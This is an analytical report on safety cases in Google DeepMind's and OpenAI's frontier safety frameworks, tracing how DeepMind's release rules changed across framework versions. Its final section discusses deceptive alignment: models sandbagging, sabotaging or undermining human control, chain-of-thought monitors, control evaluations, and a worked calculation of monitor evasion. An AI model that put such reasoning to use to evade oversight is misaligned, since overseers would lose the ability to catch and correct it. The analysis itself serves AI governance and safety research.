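# Safety case language in Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's frontier safety frameworks

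## What is a safety case, and what would make one decide a release?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence and open to review, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, petrochemical works and railways write safety cases for regulators, who can withhold a licence if they find the argument inadequate. Since 2024, some developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have used the term in rules they set themselves. Google DeepMind used it in its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, made a safety case a condition of release in February 2025 and narrowed its role in April 2026. OpenAI did not use the term in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, but in September 2026 it called safety cases a goal for frontier training.

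Both documents are frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities a developer tests for and what it requires once a model has them. A company can follow such a policy by arguing from its test results to a conclusion about risk, in a way that could show the model should not be released. It can also follow the policy by producing an evaluation checklist, which lists the tests run and safeguards installed without stating how they support any conclusion about risk. Outsiders can easily confuse the two because most of the contents are the same.

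### Origins in nuclear power, oil and rail

Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety cases by University of York researchers. The practice spread after accidents. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

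In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, the safety engineer Tim Kelly (2003) observed that the organisations involved in the Piper Alpha and Clapham rail disasters had safety standards and knew something about safety, but had failed to show that they had thought about it systematically. Under the older approach, a regulator wrote a construction code and the operator complied with it. With a safety case, the operator has to identify how its particular plant could kill people and then argue that the danger is tolerably low.

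Under Kelly's definition, the writer of a safety case has to state how safe is "acceptably" safe, because nobody can achieve absolute safety. The writer also has to state the "context", meaning the conditions under which the argument holds, because almost anything is dangerous if used wrongly (Kelly's example is a house brick).

None of this guarantees good practice, even in the industries that invented the method. Feakins and colleagues call it "paper safety" when staff write a case to confirm a decision their managers have already made.

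### The papers that brought the method to AI

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) proposed that AI developers argue that the probability of their systems causing a catastrophe over a fixed period of deployment is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. It sorted the possible arguments into four kinds, using the example of a diamond that might be stolen. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who cannot walk (inability), is in jail (control), or does not steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of a reliable security service vouches for the diamond's safety (deference). Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these arguments in that order as AI systems grew more powerful.

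In 2024, the argument developers could already make was the inability argument, that a model is safe because it lacks the capabilities needed to cause the harm. Clymer and colleagues rated the capability tests behind this argument as practical and potentially strong, but weak in scalability. A model able to automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too, so its developer would need a different argument.

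In October 2024, Buhl, Sett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, published *Safety cases for frontier AI*, which breaks a safety case into four components: the scope in which it holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence. They put the burden of proof on the developer, so the reader assumes the system is unsafe until persuaded otherwise. They also ruled out calling a list of best practices a safety case, because a developer has to explain why the information it presents gives enough assurance.

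Buhl and colleagues also distinguish a safety framework, which covers all of a company's frontier models, from a safety case, which covers one system. For them, showing that a model falls below every threshold in the company's framework is only part of a safety case. The developer must also justify the framework, including why models below those thresholds are safe enough to deploy in the chosen way. This distinction matters for DeepMind and OpenAI because a company could document full compliance with its own framework without justifying the framework itself.

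The sample numbers show how widely the meaning of "acceptable" can vary. Buhl and colleagues gave an example limit of one in ten million per year on the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. If the deployment period in Clymer and colleagues' example lasts a year, their 0.1% is ten thousand times more permissive, for harms of roughly similar size. Neither group meant its figure as a recommendation. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledged that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective in other industries, though most practitioners believe they are.

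### One set of results, written two ways

The third paper, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, November 2024), came partly from the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It works out an inability argument for cyberattacks node by node, using a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, such as "this model cannot help an attacker". Evidence is whatever supports a claim, such as test scores, expert opinion or an outside review. An argument is the step that connects them. It may break a broad claim into smaller ones or replace an untestable claim with a testable one. The template also has a place for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence.

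A simplified version, with invented scores, shows how the parts fit together. A developer wants to claim that its model will not help a person without technical training find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice can. The developer cannot test this on a real power grid, so it substitutes a claim about 40 "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. Apprentices solve 15 of them on average, and the model solves 4.

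The score of 4 supports the original claim only if several other claims hold. The exercises must resemble what a real attacker does. The figure of 15 must be a fair measure of an apprentice. The testers must have drawn out the model's full ability by giving it software tools and fine-tuning it (training it further on worked examples). The model must not have been sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. As defeaters, Goemans and colleagues mention that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick exercises the model does badly on, and that a hostile state might fine-tune the model on a private collection of vulnerabilities that the evaluators have never seen.

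The same work, as a checklist:

- Vulnerability exercises run: 4 of 40 solved
- Apprentice baseline measured: 15 of 40
- Testing with tools and fine-tuning: done
- Outside experts consulted: yes
- Monitoring after release: in place

Every line of the checklist is true and the list is useful, but it doesn't explain why 4 out of 40 means that the model adds little danger. If the next model solves 14, the checklist hardly changes, because the score is still below the baseline, but the argument becomes much weaker. The gap of eleven exercises allowed for unrepresentative exercises and imperfect testing, and it has shrunk to one. Clymer and colleagues call such a gap a margin of safety. In a post about the UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, the institute's staff likewise write that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the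 threshold.

The post also points out, in the companies' favour, that anyone who uses capability tests to show that a system is safe is already making an inability argument, just without writing it out. For a weak model, the missing steps may be short and uncontroversial, so a bare checklist may do little harm.

### The frameworks and the Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to deploy a model only if they assessed that residual risk, the risk remaining after mitigations, would stay below those thresholds. In extreme cases, according to the UK government's press release, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Companies without a published framework had until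 the Paris summit in early 2025 to publish one.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by an independent evaluation group, lists Google DeepMind and OpenAI among three signatories that already had detailed policies before the Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind dates its first version to 17 May, four days before the British government published the commitments. For these two companies, the commitments mainly added a public promise to policies they could otherwise have rewritten or dropped at will. METR later counted twelve developers with frontier safety policies. The signatories promised to assess residual risk but not to write safety cases, and they left open how they would justify their assessments to anyone else.

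Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, is built around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), capabilities at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The CCLs cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and the automation of AI research. DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to a CCL, and sets an alert threshold somewhat below each one to warn that the model may reach it before the next assessment. A model that reaches the alert threshold gets a response plan, which usually means tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and deployment mitigations such as refusal training and monitoring. DeepMind then assesses the residual risk, drawing on a "supplemental safety case" if the model has reached a CCL,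 and decides whether that risk is acceptable. Version 3.1 also added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), a lower tier for significant but not severe harm.

OpenAI uses the same sequence under other names. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold needs safeguards before deployment, and one at the Critical threshold also needs them during development. Staff write a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report on how the safeguards address the ways severe harm could occur. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a "cross-functional body" according to OpenAI's 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, reviews both reports and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, who decide.

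### Five tests

Whether such a sequence amounts to a safety case depends on what people write at each step, and a document's title is poor evidence of that. Kelly warned that an organisation can have a document called the Safety Case but no actual safety case, because the document contains no compelling argument. Conversely, Buhl and colleagues thought that system cards, the public documents developers issue with a model to describe its testing and safeguards, arguably already made inability arguments without using the term. Five tests, drawn from older industries and the 2024 papers, can be used to judge a document by its content rather than its vocabulary.

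A safety case should state a claim and a level of acceptable risk. If the claim is only that risk is "acceptable", no result can contradict it. Aviation authorities use a grid of five severities and five likelihoods, in which worse outcomes have to be rarer. Makers of self-driving cars often claim that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. Goemans and colleagues declined to give a number, on the grounds that nobody can yet reliably tie evaluation scores to a probability of harm. That seems a fair reason, and it would be unreasonable to fail a company for omitting a number. But the safety case then has to define "unacceptable" in some other way, such as the comparison with an apprentice, so that a reader can name a result that would have refuted the claim.

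A safety case must also state the reasoning that links its evidence to its claims. Kelly had reviewed safety cases with hundreds of pages of fault trees and failure tables but little explanation of how these related to the safety objectives, so readers had to guess at the argument. Specialists also omit this reasoning. Feakins and colleagues point out that in Goemans and colleagues' template, the claim about novel kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument linking them. The evidence is that the developer will monitor for new attacks, revise the safety case and respond to emergencies. Monitoring detects an attack after it has begun, so the argument also needs a reason to think the response would come in time. Goemans and colleagues list this worry as a defeater but don't answer it.

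People whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to find that it is. Feakins and colleagues report a version of this complaint about frontier AI from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. The standard remedy is to have someone look for counter-evidence and attack the argument. In its *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence tells its staff to challenge the evidence and arguments throughout a system's life "in an attempt to refute them", and to take the system out of service if what they find is serious enough.

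Clymer and colleagues wanted to go further by having outside experts write an opposing "risk case", which would in effect put the AI system on trial. They took the idea from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that proponents of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. A release decision does not depend on settling this disagreement about format, but it does depend on whether the document includes the strongest known evidence against the claim, with a reply.

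Someone who did not write the safety case should review it. Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which one team writes the case, another reviews it, and senior managers or a regulator decide. They call a capable review body a core lesson from other industries, but concede that an ethics board, though more independent than an internal safety team, has less time and less hands-on knowledge of the models. The Ministry of Defence also requires an official who sets aside independent advice to write a justification, with evidence. This rule takes little effort to follow and would suit an AI company well. It lets later readers see that there was a disagreement and judge who had the better argument.

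Last, somebody must have the power to stop the release on the basis of the safety case. That power makes this a go/no-go decision, meaning a decision to release or withhold a model on criteria that could produce either answer. The Ministry of Defence treats "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion for a safety case, and its safety regulator can withdraw the approvals needed to operate equipment. A risk that remains unacceptable after every practicable measure is escalated to senior officers or officials at two-star rank, who may accept it for overriding military necessity if they record the circumstances and reasons in writing. The process remains credible despite such exceptions because anyone with access to the file can find out who made them and why.

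AI companies are in a weaker position because the people who write a safety case, review it and decide on the release mostly work for the same employer. Goemans and colleagues count developers' strong incentives not to shut a model down or withdraw it from the market as a defeater. Timing makes this worse. Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise AI safety cases because developers write them once the model exists, whereas an aircraft maker builds its argument from design decisions onward and does not rest it on test flights having ended without a crash. The Ministry of Defence wants staff to begin at the concept stage, partly so that they reach any unfavourable conclusion before spending too much time and money. A reviewer who first sees the argument shortly before launch would have to reject a finished product after the company has paid to train it and while competitors' models are on sale.

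## How did safety cases enter DeepMind's rules for release?

All four versions of Google DeepMind's framework use the term "safety case", but each gives safety cases a different role. In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (May 2024), a safety case was part of one optional package of safeguards. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) required a governance body to approve the safety case for a model with a dangerous capability before the model could go on general release. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) extended that rule to more kinds of release, and *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) made the safety case a supplement to another document.

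| Version | What DeepMind checks before release | Which releases wait for the check | What the safeguards must achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Safeguards against a target set by a safety case, at deployment level 2 only | Those assigned to level 2 (DeepMind had assigned none) | Incidents "below a prespecified amount" |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | A safety case for each CCL reached | General public release | Severe risks "minimised to an appropriate level" |
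| 3.0 (September 2025) | A safety case for each CCL reached | All external releases, plus large-scale internal use of models that speed up AI research | Added likelihood of severe harm "reduced to an acceptable level" |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | A residual risk assessment, with a safety case if the model has reached a CCL | All external releases, plus high-risk internal use of models at the AI research and misalignment thresholds | Added likelihood of harm "reduced to an acceptable level" |

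### Version 1.0: a target without a number

In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) called version 1.0 "exploratory" and described the risks it addressed as "beyond the reach of present-day models". They hoped to have the framework fully working by early 2025. DeepMind planned to describe a range of safeguards first and match them to dangerous capabilities later.

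Google DeepMind sorted its safeguards against misuse into four levels. Level 0 was the status quo of safety training and general filters. Level 1 added the industry's usual safeguards against the specific capability, along with periodic red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat a system's safeguards. Level 2 was titled "Safety case with red team validation". Level 3 called for high confidence that nobody could access the capability, and DeepMind acknowledged that achieving this was an open research problem.

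At level 2, staff would first write a safety case that considered the capability and the setting in which people would use the model, and use it to set a "robustness target" for the safeguards. They would then build safeguards similar to those at level 1, aiming to keep incidents below a number set beforehand. A red team would attack the safeguards, and DeepMind would release the model only after showing that they met the target.

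Suppose, to use invented numbers, that DeepMind expects 1,000 attempts a year to use its model for a cyberattack, and will accept at most 10 in which the model gives the attacker serious help. The safeguards then have to stop 99% of attempts. If the red team gets through 3% of the time, DeepMind should expect about 30 incidents a year, and the release has to wait. People who want to launch the model can dispute the estimate of 1,000 attempts, but they can't argue that stopping 97% is good enough, because they agreed to 99% before they saw the result.

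This rule came closer than any of DeepMind's other misuse rules to stating how much risk was acceptable, but DeepMind did not publish an amount, and it called the safeguards at every level "illustrative". It reasoned that some misuse is hard to tell apart from legitimate use and that the danger depends on the setting, so staff would have to tailor the safeguards case by case. It also left for future work the decision about which CCLs called for which level of safeguards. Version 1.0 had seven CCLs, ranging from helping an amateur develop a known biological threat to automating AI research completely. DeepMind could have assigned all seven to level 1 and complied with version 1.0 without writing a safety case.

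Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) immediately complained, in *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, that the document "doesn't contain commitments" and hardly discussed what DeepMind would do in response to its test results. In *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* (2024), he pointed out that DeepMind often used the word "aim" but never "commit". He thought the framework was too imprecise for DeepMind to commit to even if it wanted to. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, thought any framework was far better than none but agreed with Stein-Perlman's verdict: "We have mitigation levels, but we have no mitigation plans."

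Rohin Shah, one of the framework's developers at DeepMind, replied under Stein-Perlman's post that the company preferred to "try it out for a while" because the science was at an early stage. He added that DeepMind was already testing its models for dangerous capabilities, though it had not formally promised to. Shah also clarified that "deployment" meant external deployment unless DeepMind said otherwise. Most of these rules therefore did not cover Google's own use of its models.

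Shah's defence was reasonable for a company that believed its models were far from the thresholds. A trial period does no harm if firmer rules replace it before they are needed, so the criticism is best judged by what DeepMind wrote next.

### Version 2.0: approval before general release

Nine months later, Google DeepMind supplied the missing link between capabilities and safeguards. It abolished the four deployment levels and adopted a single process, derived from level 2, that "will be applied" to any model reaching a misuse CCL. There were now five of these, covering weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. The process has three steps:

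1. Staff develop safeguards and a safety case together, revising both as they test the safeguards and study how attackers might behave.
2. A "corporate governance body" reviews the safety case. General release takes place only after that body finds the case adequate for each CCL the model has reached.
3. After release, staff update the safety case through more red-teaming and revised accounts of the threat, and may update the safeguards too.

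DeepMind's announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), put the second step more bluntly, saying that release would occur "only if it is approved". Version 2.0 was a substantial answer to Stein-Perlman. Version 1.0 had left unclear what would happen if a model reached a CCL, but now DeepMind would have to write a safety case, which somebody could reject.

DeepMind also defined "safety case" for the first time, as "an assessable argument" showing how the severe risks associated with a model's CCLs "have been minimised to an appropriate level". For further reading, it pointed to the UK AI Security Institute's template for inability arguments and to the paper by Buhl and colleagues. The word "assessable" keeps the requirement that someone else be able to review the argument. But the definition is narrower than Kelly's because it covers only the dangers that DeepMind has already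 turned into CCLs, so staff could write a complete safety case by this definition without considering a danger that the framework leaves out.

DeepMind changed the definition slightly in later versions, writing "reduced to an appropriate level" in version 3.0 and "reduced to an acceptable level" in version 3.1. Reducing a risk is a weaker requirement than minimising it, which suggests making it as small as possible. This may be only a change of style, since the 2025 announcement had already used "acceptable" where the framework used "appropriate". The larger problem is that DeepMind never explained how a reviewer would recognise either level.

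In version 1.0, the safety case was one way to set a standard before the tests. Version 2.0 dropped the prespecified number of incidents and the robustness target. Staff now developed the safety case alongside the safeguards and used it to assess them. In the invented example, the team could look at the 3% failure rate and then argue that 3% was appropriate. They might be right, if attempts were rare or the model's help was minor, but the rules no longer prevented them from choosing a standard that fitted the result.

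DeepMind explained in a note why it was extending the level 2 process to every CCL, but not why it had removed the number. It could have given the decent reason that nobody knows how many people will try to misuse a new model, or how well a red team's success rate predicts theirs. Goemans and colleagues declined to put a number on risk for much the same reason. DeepMind was not unusual in leaving out a number. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management and found that none set a measurable threshold for its safeguards, such as a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

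Still, version 1.0 had only called for staff to fix an amount before testing. The amount did not have to be an accurate forecast or be made public. DeepMind could have kept the practice of setting a standard in advance by using an internal number or a description, such as "a red team of this skill should fail to get a working attack in a month of trying".

Folding level 3 into the common process also had a drawback. In version 1.0, DeepMind had set a separate standard for capabilities dangerous enough to need it, which was near-certainty that nobody could reach them. Under version 2.0, a model that can fully automate AI research goes through the same deployment process as one that makes simple cyberattacks cheaper. A good safety case would need much stronger evidence for the first model, but the people who write and review the case have to make that judgement themselves.

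Version 1.0 could not have stopped a release with a number that DeepMind had not set, for a level it had not assigned to any capability. The review in version 2.0 applies to every CCL and can stop a release, even if its standard is vague, so version 2.0 was the stronger document in that respect. But version 2.0 was also the natural point at which to set the missing number, and DeepMind removed the placeholder instead.

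Two other qualifications weakened the new rule. DeepMind defined general availability as public release for production use "without the imposition of significant user or use restrictions", so a trial with selected customers did not need an approved safety case. It also wrote that its adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", so critics who had complained about the lack of commitments could fairly reply that DeepMind might still abandon this one. DeepMind deleted that sentence in version 3.0, but it still argued that such safeguards protect society only if every relevant company adopts them.

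### Version 3.0: more releases and more discretion

In September 2025, Google DeepMind changed "general availability" to "external deployments" in its release rule, which extended the rule to limited trials and previews. It also moved AI research out of the misuse category and gave it a separate process. For models at an AI research Critical Capability Level, "large scale internal deployments" also required an approved safety case first.

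*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explained that models at this level might act in ways nobody had directed, and that companies would probably build them into AI development and deployment. A rule that applied only at public release would come too late to address that danger. Stein-Perlman had made the same point about version 1.0, arguing that much of the risk might come from a company using its own systems for AI research. Version 3.0 addressed his concern for AI research, but it still didn't require an approved safety case before Google internally used a model that had reached only a misuse CCL.

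DeepMind also gave a fuller account of what a safety case for misuse might contain. In version 2.0, it had named only the likelihood and consequences of misuse, as examples. In version 3.0, it listed five factors that the authors could consider:

- how far the safeguards have reduced the risk, judging for example by how often the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks;
- how likely and how serious misuse would be, including the chance that the model's abilities improve after the assessment or that someone gets round the safeguards;
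- the scale of the release, since a small private one may carry much less risk;
- what other publicly available models can do, and how well their developers protect them;
- how often people have tried this kind of misuse before, and with what results.

For AI research, DeepMind left out the comparison with other companies' models and added the model's own tendencies, such as signs of misalignment.

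The list is useful because a reviewer can ask why a safety case has ignored one of the factors on it. However, DeepMind wrote that the assessment "could take into account" such factors, so a misuse case may leave some out. DeepMind also gave no guidance on weighing them. If a model resists 97% of attacks, for example, a case for giving it to 50 vetted researchers might succeed, while a case for giving it to everyone might fail. That flexibility is sensible and is a good reason to ask for an argument instead of a score, but it also means that an outsider who knew the test results could not predict the decision.

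Under Version 3.0, the governance function will find the safeguards adequate if the evidence suggests that "the increase in likelihood of severe harm has been reduced to an acceptable level". This criterion is nearly circular because it doesn't define "acceptable". DeepMind acknowledged that its assessments would often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Under version 3.0, a model below every CCL needs no safety case. DeepMind considers the severe risk from such a model acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities" needed to contribute much to severe harm. DeepMind may still add safeguards for other reasons. This is a one-sentence inability argument, and by Buhl and colleagues' standard it is incomplete without a defence of the thresholds. The most important decision may therefore come before anyone writes a safety case, when staff judge whether the model has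 reached a CCL.

The wording of the CCLs therefore affects the strength of the rule. Flynn and colleagues wrote that they had sharpened the definitions to pick out the most critical threats, but Stelling and colleagues concluded that the definitions had become less precise. For example, version 1.0 illustrated the AI research threshold with a threefold improvement in the pace of algorithmic progress. Version 2.0 used AI progress at twice its 2020–2024 rate, and version 3.0 has progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without a figure. DeepMind made a similar change to its cyber threshold, replacing a tenfold cut in an attacker's costs with enough assistance to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

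Both descriptions have some merit. Expected harm is a better basis for a threshold than cost, because an attack can become ten times cheaper without becoming much more common. But testers can measure a cut in cost more easily than a rise in expected harm, and a company that wants to avoid the safety case process has more room to decide that a model falls short of the harm threshold, because it is vaguer.

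Stelling and colleagues also noticed that DeepMind had weakened the third step. In version 2.0 a safety case "will be updated" after release, but in version 3.0 it "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring. DeepMind did add a requirement that staff submit any material update for review. Stelling and colleagues cautioned that public wording may not reflect internal practice, and that a company might simplify its published rules while tightening its actual ones. They complained that, without a change log and stated reasons, outsiders could not tell whether DeepMind had weakened its practice or only its wording.

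### Version 3.1: the safety case becomes a supplement

Under version 3.0, the governance function had to decide whether the safety case was adequate, but Google DeepMind now asks it to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable, under version 3.1. Staff write a residual risk assessment for any model that reaches a TCL or a CCL, and for a model that has reached a CCL, the assessment "will be supplemented with a safety case".

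A reviewer who must approve a safety case can refuse because the argument is poor, even if they suspect the model is safe. If the reviewer must instead judge the residual risk, they can approve the release despite the poor argument, based on the rest of the file. Safety cases exist to make the developer persuade reviewers with a written argument, and this second kind of review would remove that requirement.

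Version 3.1 can be read more generously. In the rule on review, DeepMind added in brackets that the decision on residual risk includes "a safety case where a CCL has been reached". The text is unclear, but this may mean that the governance function must also approve the safety case, in which case little has changed for the most dangerous models.

It is also unclear what belongs in the safety case and what belongs in the residual risk assessment. The five factors that version 3.0 listed for a misuse safety case reappear almost word for word as factors for the residual risk assessment. DeepMind's new glossary lists most of them again as considerations for the safety case. An engineer following these instructions could write the same material twice, or write a thorough assessment and a two-page safety case that refers to it.

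There is a good argument for the new arrangement, since earlier versions required no formal assessment below the CCLs of whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. Version 3.1 requires one at the lower TCLs, where a full safety case for every model might be excessive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that companies' frameworks commonly call for "a residual risk analysis or a safety case" once safeguards are in place. DeepMind asks for both at its CCLs. Version 3.1 also tightened the wording that introduces DeepMind's conditions for accepting a model's risk, from "if, for example" to "if".

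DeepMind did not draw attention to the change. Version 3.1 was the first to itemise substantive revisions in the framework document itself, which partly answers Stelling and colleagues. DeepMind had earlier summarised the main updates in its announcements. The list mentions the TCLs, stronger security, the glossary and "more detail on our risk management process", but not the safety case's new position, which specialists could easily miss. A researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI reviewed the revisions in detail in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) and judged them an improvement overall, but mentioned safety cases only as a glossary term.

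Version 3.1 also relaxed the rules for small releases. Google DeepMind may skip the capability assessment for a "low-risk" external deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the governance function finds that the residual risk would be acceptable "even if the model has reached" a TCL or CCL. According to a note, this includes a safety case where the model has reached a CCL. This requirement is puzzling because, without the assessment, DeepMind may not know whether the model has reached one.

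The most sensible interpretation is that staff assume the worst about the model and argue that a handful of trusted people could do little harm with it. For a small trial, this may be a better argument than one based on test scores, because it doesn't require testers to have found everything the model can do. Its weak point is that the definition of "low-risk" covers "small scale and private releases" to particular groups without limiting the number of users.

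For internal use, DeepMind replaced "large scale" with "high-risk", meaning uses that could enable severe harm, such as building Google's security infrastructure or automating AI research. The new wording is better matched to the potential for harm. Ten engineers who let a model rewrite security software could do more damage than 10,000 employees who use it to summarise meetings, and version 3.0 might have covered only the 10,000. But someone at the company now has to classify a use as high-risk before the rule applies, and people are more likely to disagree about risk than about scale.

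### The language on pausing

An approved safety case controls when a model may be released. A developer may also need to stop training a model, for instance if it can't yet protect the weights from theft. DeepMind addressed stopping training most directly in the first version of its framework, but has since removed the passage.

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind said that if a model set off the early warning tests before suitable safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise set of warning tests. Mowshowitz, despite his low opinion of the framework, took this as a promise to halt until the safeguards were in place, overlooking that DeepMind could choose additional protocols instead. Whichever course it chose, DeepMind meant to ensure that no model would reach a CCL without appropriate security, and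 that it would not deploy a model at a CCL without appropriate safeguards.

In version 2.0, the plan for a model whose risks exceeded the available safeguards "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". DeepMind no longer said it would do either, and its announcement of version 2.0 did not mention the change. The approval rule in the same document partly compensated by requiring an adequate safety case before general release, but it did not restrict development.

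Versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no equivalent sentence. In the closest passage in version 3.0, DeepMind says it is confident that it can "reliably prevent models posing unacceptable levels of risk from being deployed". Version 3.1 drops the word "reliably". Both statements concern deployment. Both versions also make adequate security one of the conditions for deeming a model's risk acceptable for "further development or deployment". DeepMind does not say that development should stop if security falls short, though a reader could infer it, and it may accept weaker security than it recommends if it judges the protection adequate on other grounds. Neither version makes the safeguards against misuse a condition of further development.

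Other companies softened similar promises. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks, records that Anthropic first committed to "pause the scaling" or delay deployment whenever its safety procedures fell behind. In the next version, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they studied used phrases such as "may consider" when writing about pausing.

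In version 2.0, DeepMind followed the sentence about putting work on hold with one saying that, for a model still far from a CCL, the response might simply be more capability testing. In version 3.0, it deleted the sentence about a hold and kept the one about testing. In version 3.1, it rewrote the remaining sentence to say that, if the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from a CCL, the response may include "updating the alert threshold". Changing the threshold can be reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but DeepMind's published instructions for a model that has crossed an alert threshold no longer mention stopping work on the model.

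## What became of DeepMind's safety cases for deceptive alignment?

DeepMind's misuse rules concern people who want to do harm with a model, but a model might also do harm that nobody asked for by working against the people in charge of it. Version 1.0 listed "Misaligned AI" under future work and said that protecting against it might take new evaluations and controls. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* that DeepMind had yet to make any of its plans for misalignment. Version 1.0 did have a CCL for autonomy, which a model would reach if it could acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware, but DeepMind described the danger there as people misusing the model.

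In February 2025, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework dropped the autonomy CCL and moved most of the risk that CCL had covered into a new section on deceptive alignment. That section, less than two pages long, gave the clearest explanation in any of the framework's four versions of what a safety case would have to argue, but DeepMind deleted the explanation seven months later.

### Two arguments, and a level where neither works

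Google DeepMind defined deceptive alignment as "the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control over AI systems". Researchers elsewhere usually use the term more narrowly, for a model that behaves well in training because good behaviour protects some other goal. DeepMind's definition would also cover a model that openly defied its operators. The company did not say how likely it thought the risk was.

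Whatever its motives, a model needs certain abilities to undermine the people overseeing it. DeepMind concentrated on instrumental reasoning, which means working out what steps would serve a goal, and on two abilities that such reasoning can support. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running. Stealth is the ability to get round basic oversight. DeepMind set two CCLs:

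- **Instrumental Reasoning Level 1:** the model has enough of both abilities that, without further safeguards, DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".
- **Instrumental Reasoning Level 2:** DeepMind cannot detect or rule this out even while it monitors the model's relevant outputs, including its written reasoning.

For Level 1, DeepMind proposed using an automated monitor in high-stakes deployments to read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Helen King, DeepMind's senior director of responsibility, was hopeful about models that write out their reasoning in Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), comparing them to "a school exam when you have to explain your thinking".

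DeepMind then said that developers should write a safety case for each deceptive alignment risk. The case would show that the model was safe to deploy even if it were assumed to be "trying to meaningfully undermine human control". This assumption makes the problem easier, because nobody has to determine the model's actual goals. DeepMind expected developers to rely on one of two arguments. In an inability argument, the developer would claim that the model was below the threshold and so could not substantially undermine human control. In a monitoring argument, the developer would claim that an automated monitor would catch the model's malicious behaviour, and that the monitor had passed a "control evaluation", in which a red team acts as a hostile model and tries to get past the safeguards.

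DeepMind treated a model as having reached Level 2 once neither argument applied:

| Does the inability argument hold? | Does the monitoring argument hold? | Level | What DeepMind offered in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | Below Level 1 | A safety case based on inability |
| No | Yes | Level 1 | A safety case based on monitoring |
| No | No | Level 2 | "Future work" |

Level 2 is therefore the point at which DeepMind has no safety case available, and a model can reach it without changing. If a red team discovers that the monitor misses a whole class of bad behaviour, a model that was at Level 1 is now at Level 2. A better monitor would bring it back down. This doesn't fit DeepMind's general definition of a CCL, which ignores mitigations, but it may be the better kind of threshold for deciding on a release. Failing to find a good argument counts against the model, which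 puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Buhl and colleagues wanted.

In a hypothetical test, a red team attempts 200 acts of sabotage and a monitor catches 194, or 97%. In deployment, staff will shut the model down the first time they catch it. If one undetected act is enough to cause serious harm, a model that attempts sabotage has a 3% chance of succeeding. If serious harm takes five undetected acts in a row, and each has an independent 3% chance of going unnoticed, the model's chance of success is about one in 41 million. But if the monitor consistently misses some kinds of sabotage, a model that gets past it once may well do so five times, which brings the chance back near 3%. All three calculations use the same test result, so a safety case based on monitoring has to show which one applies to the real deployment, and why.

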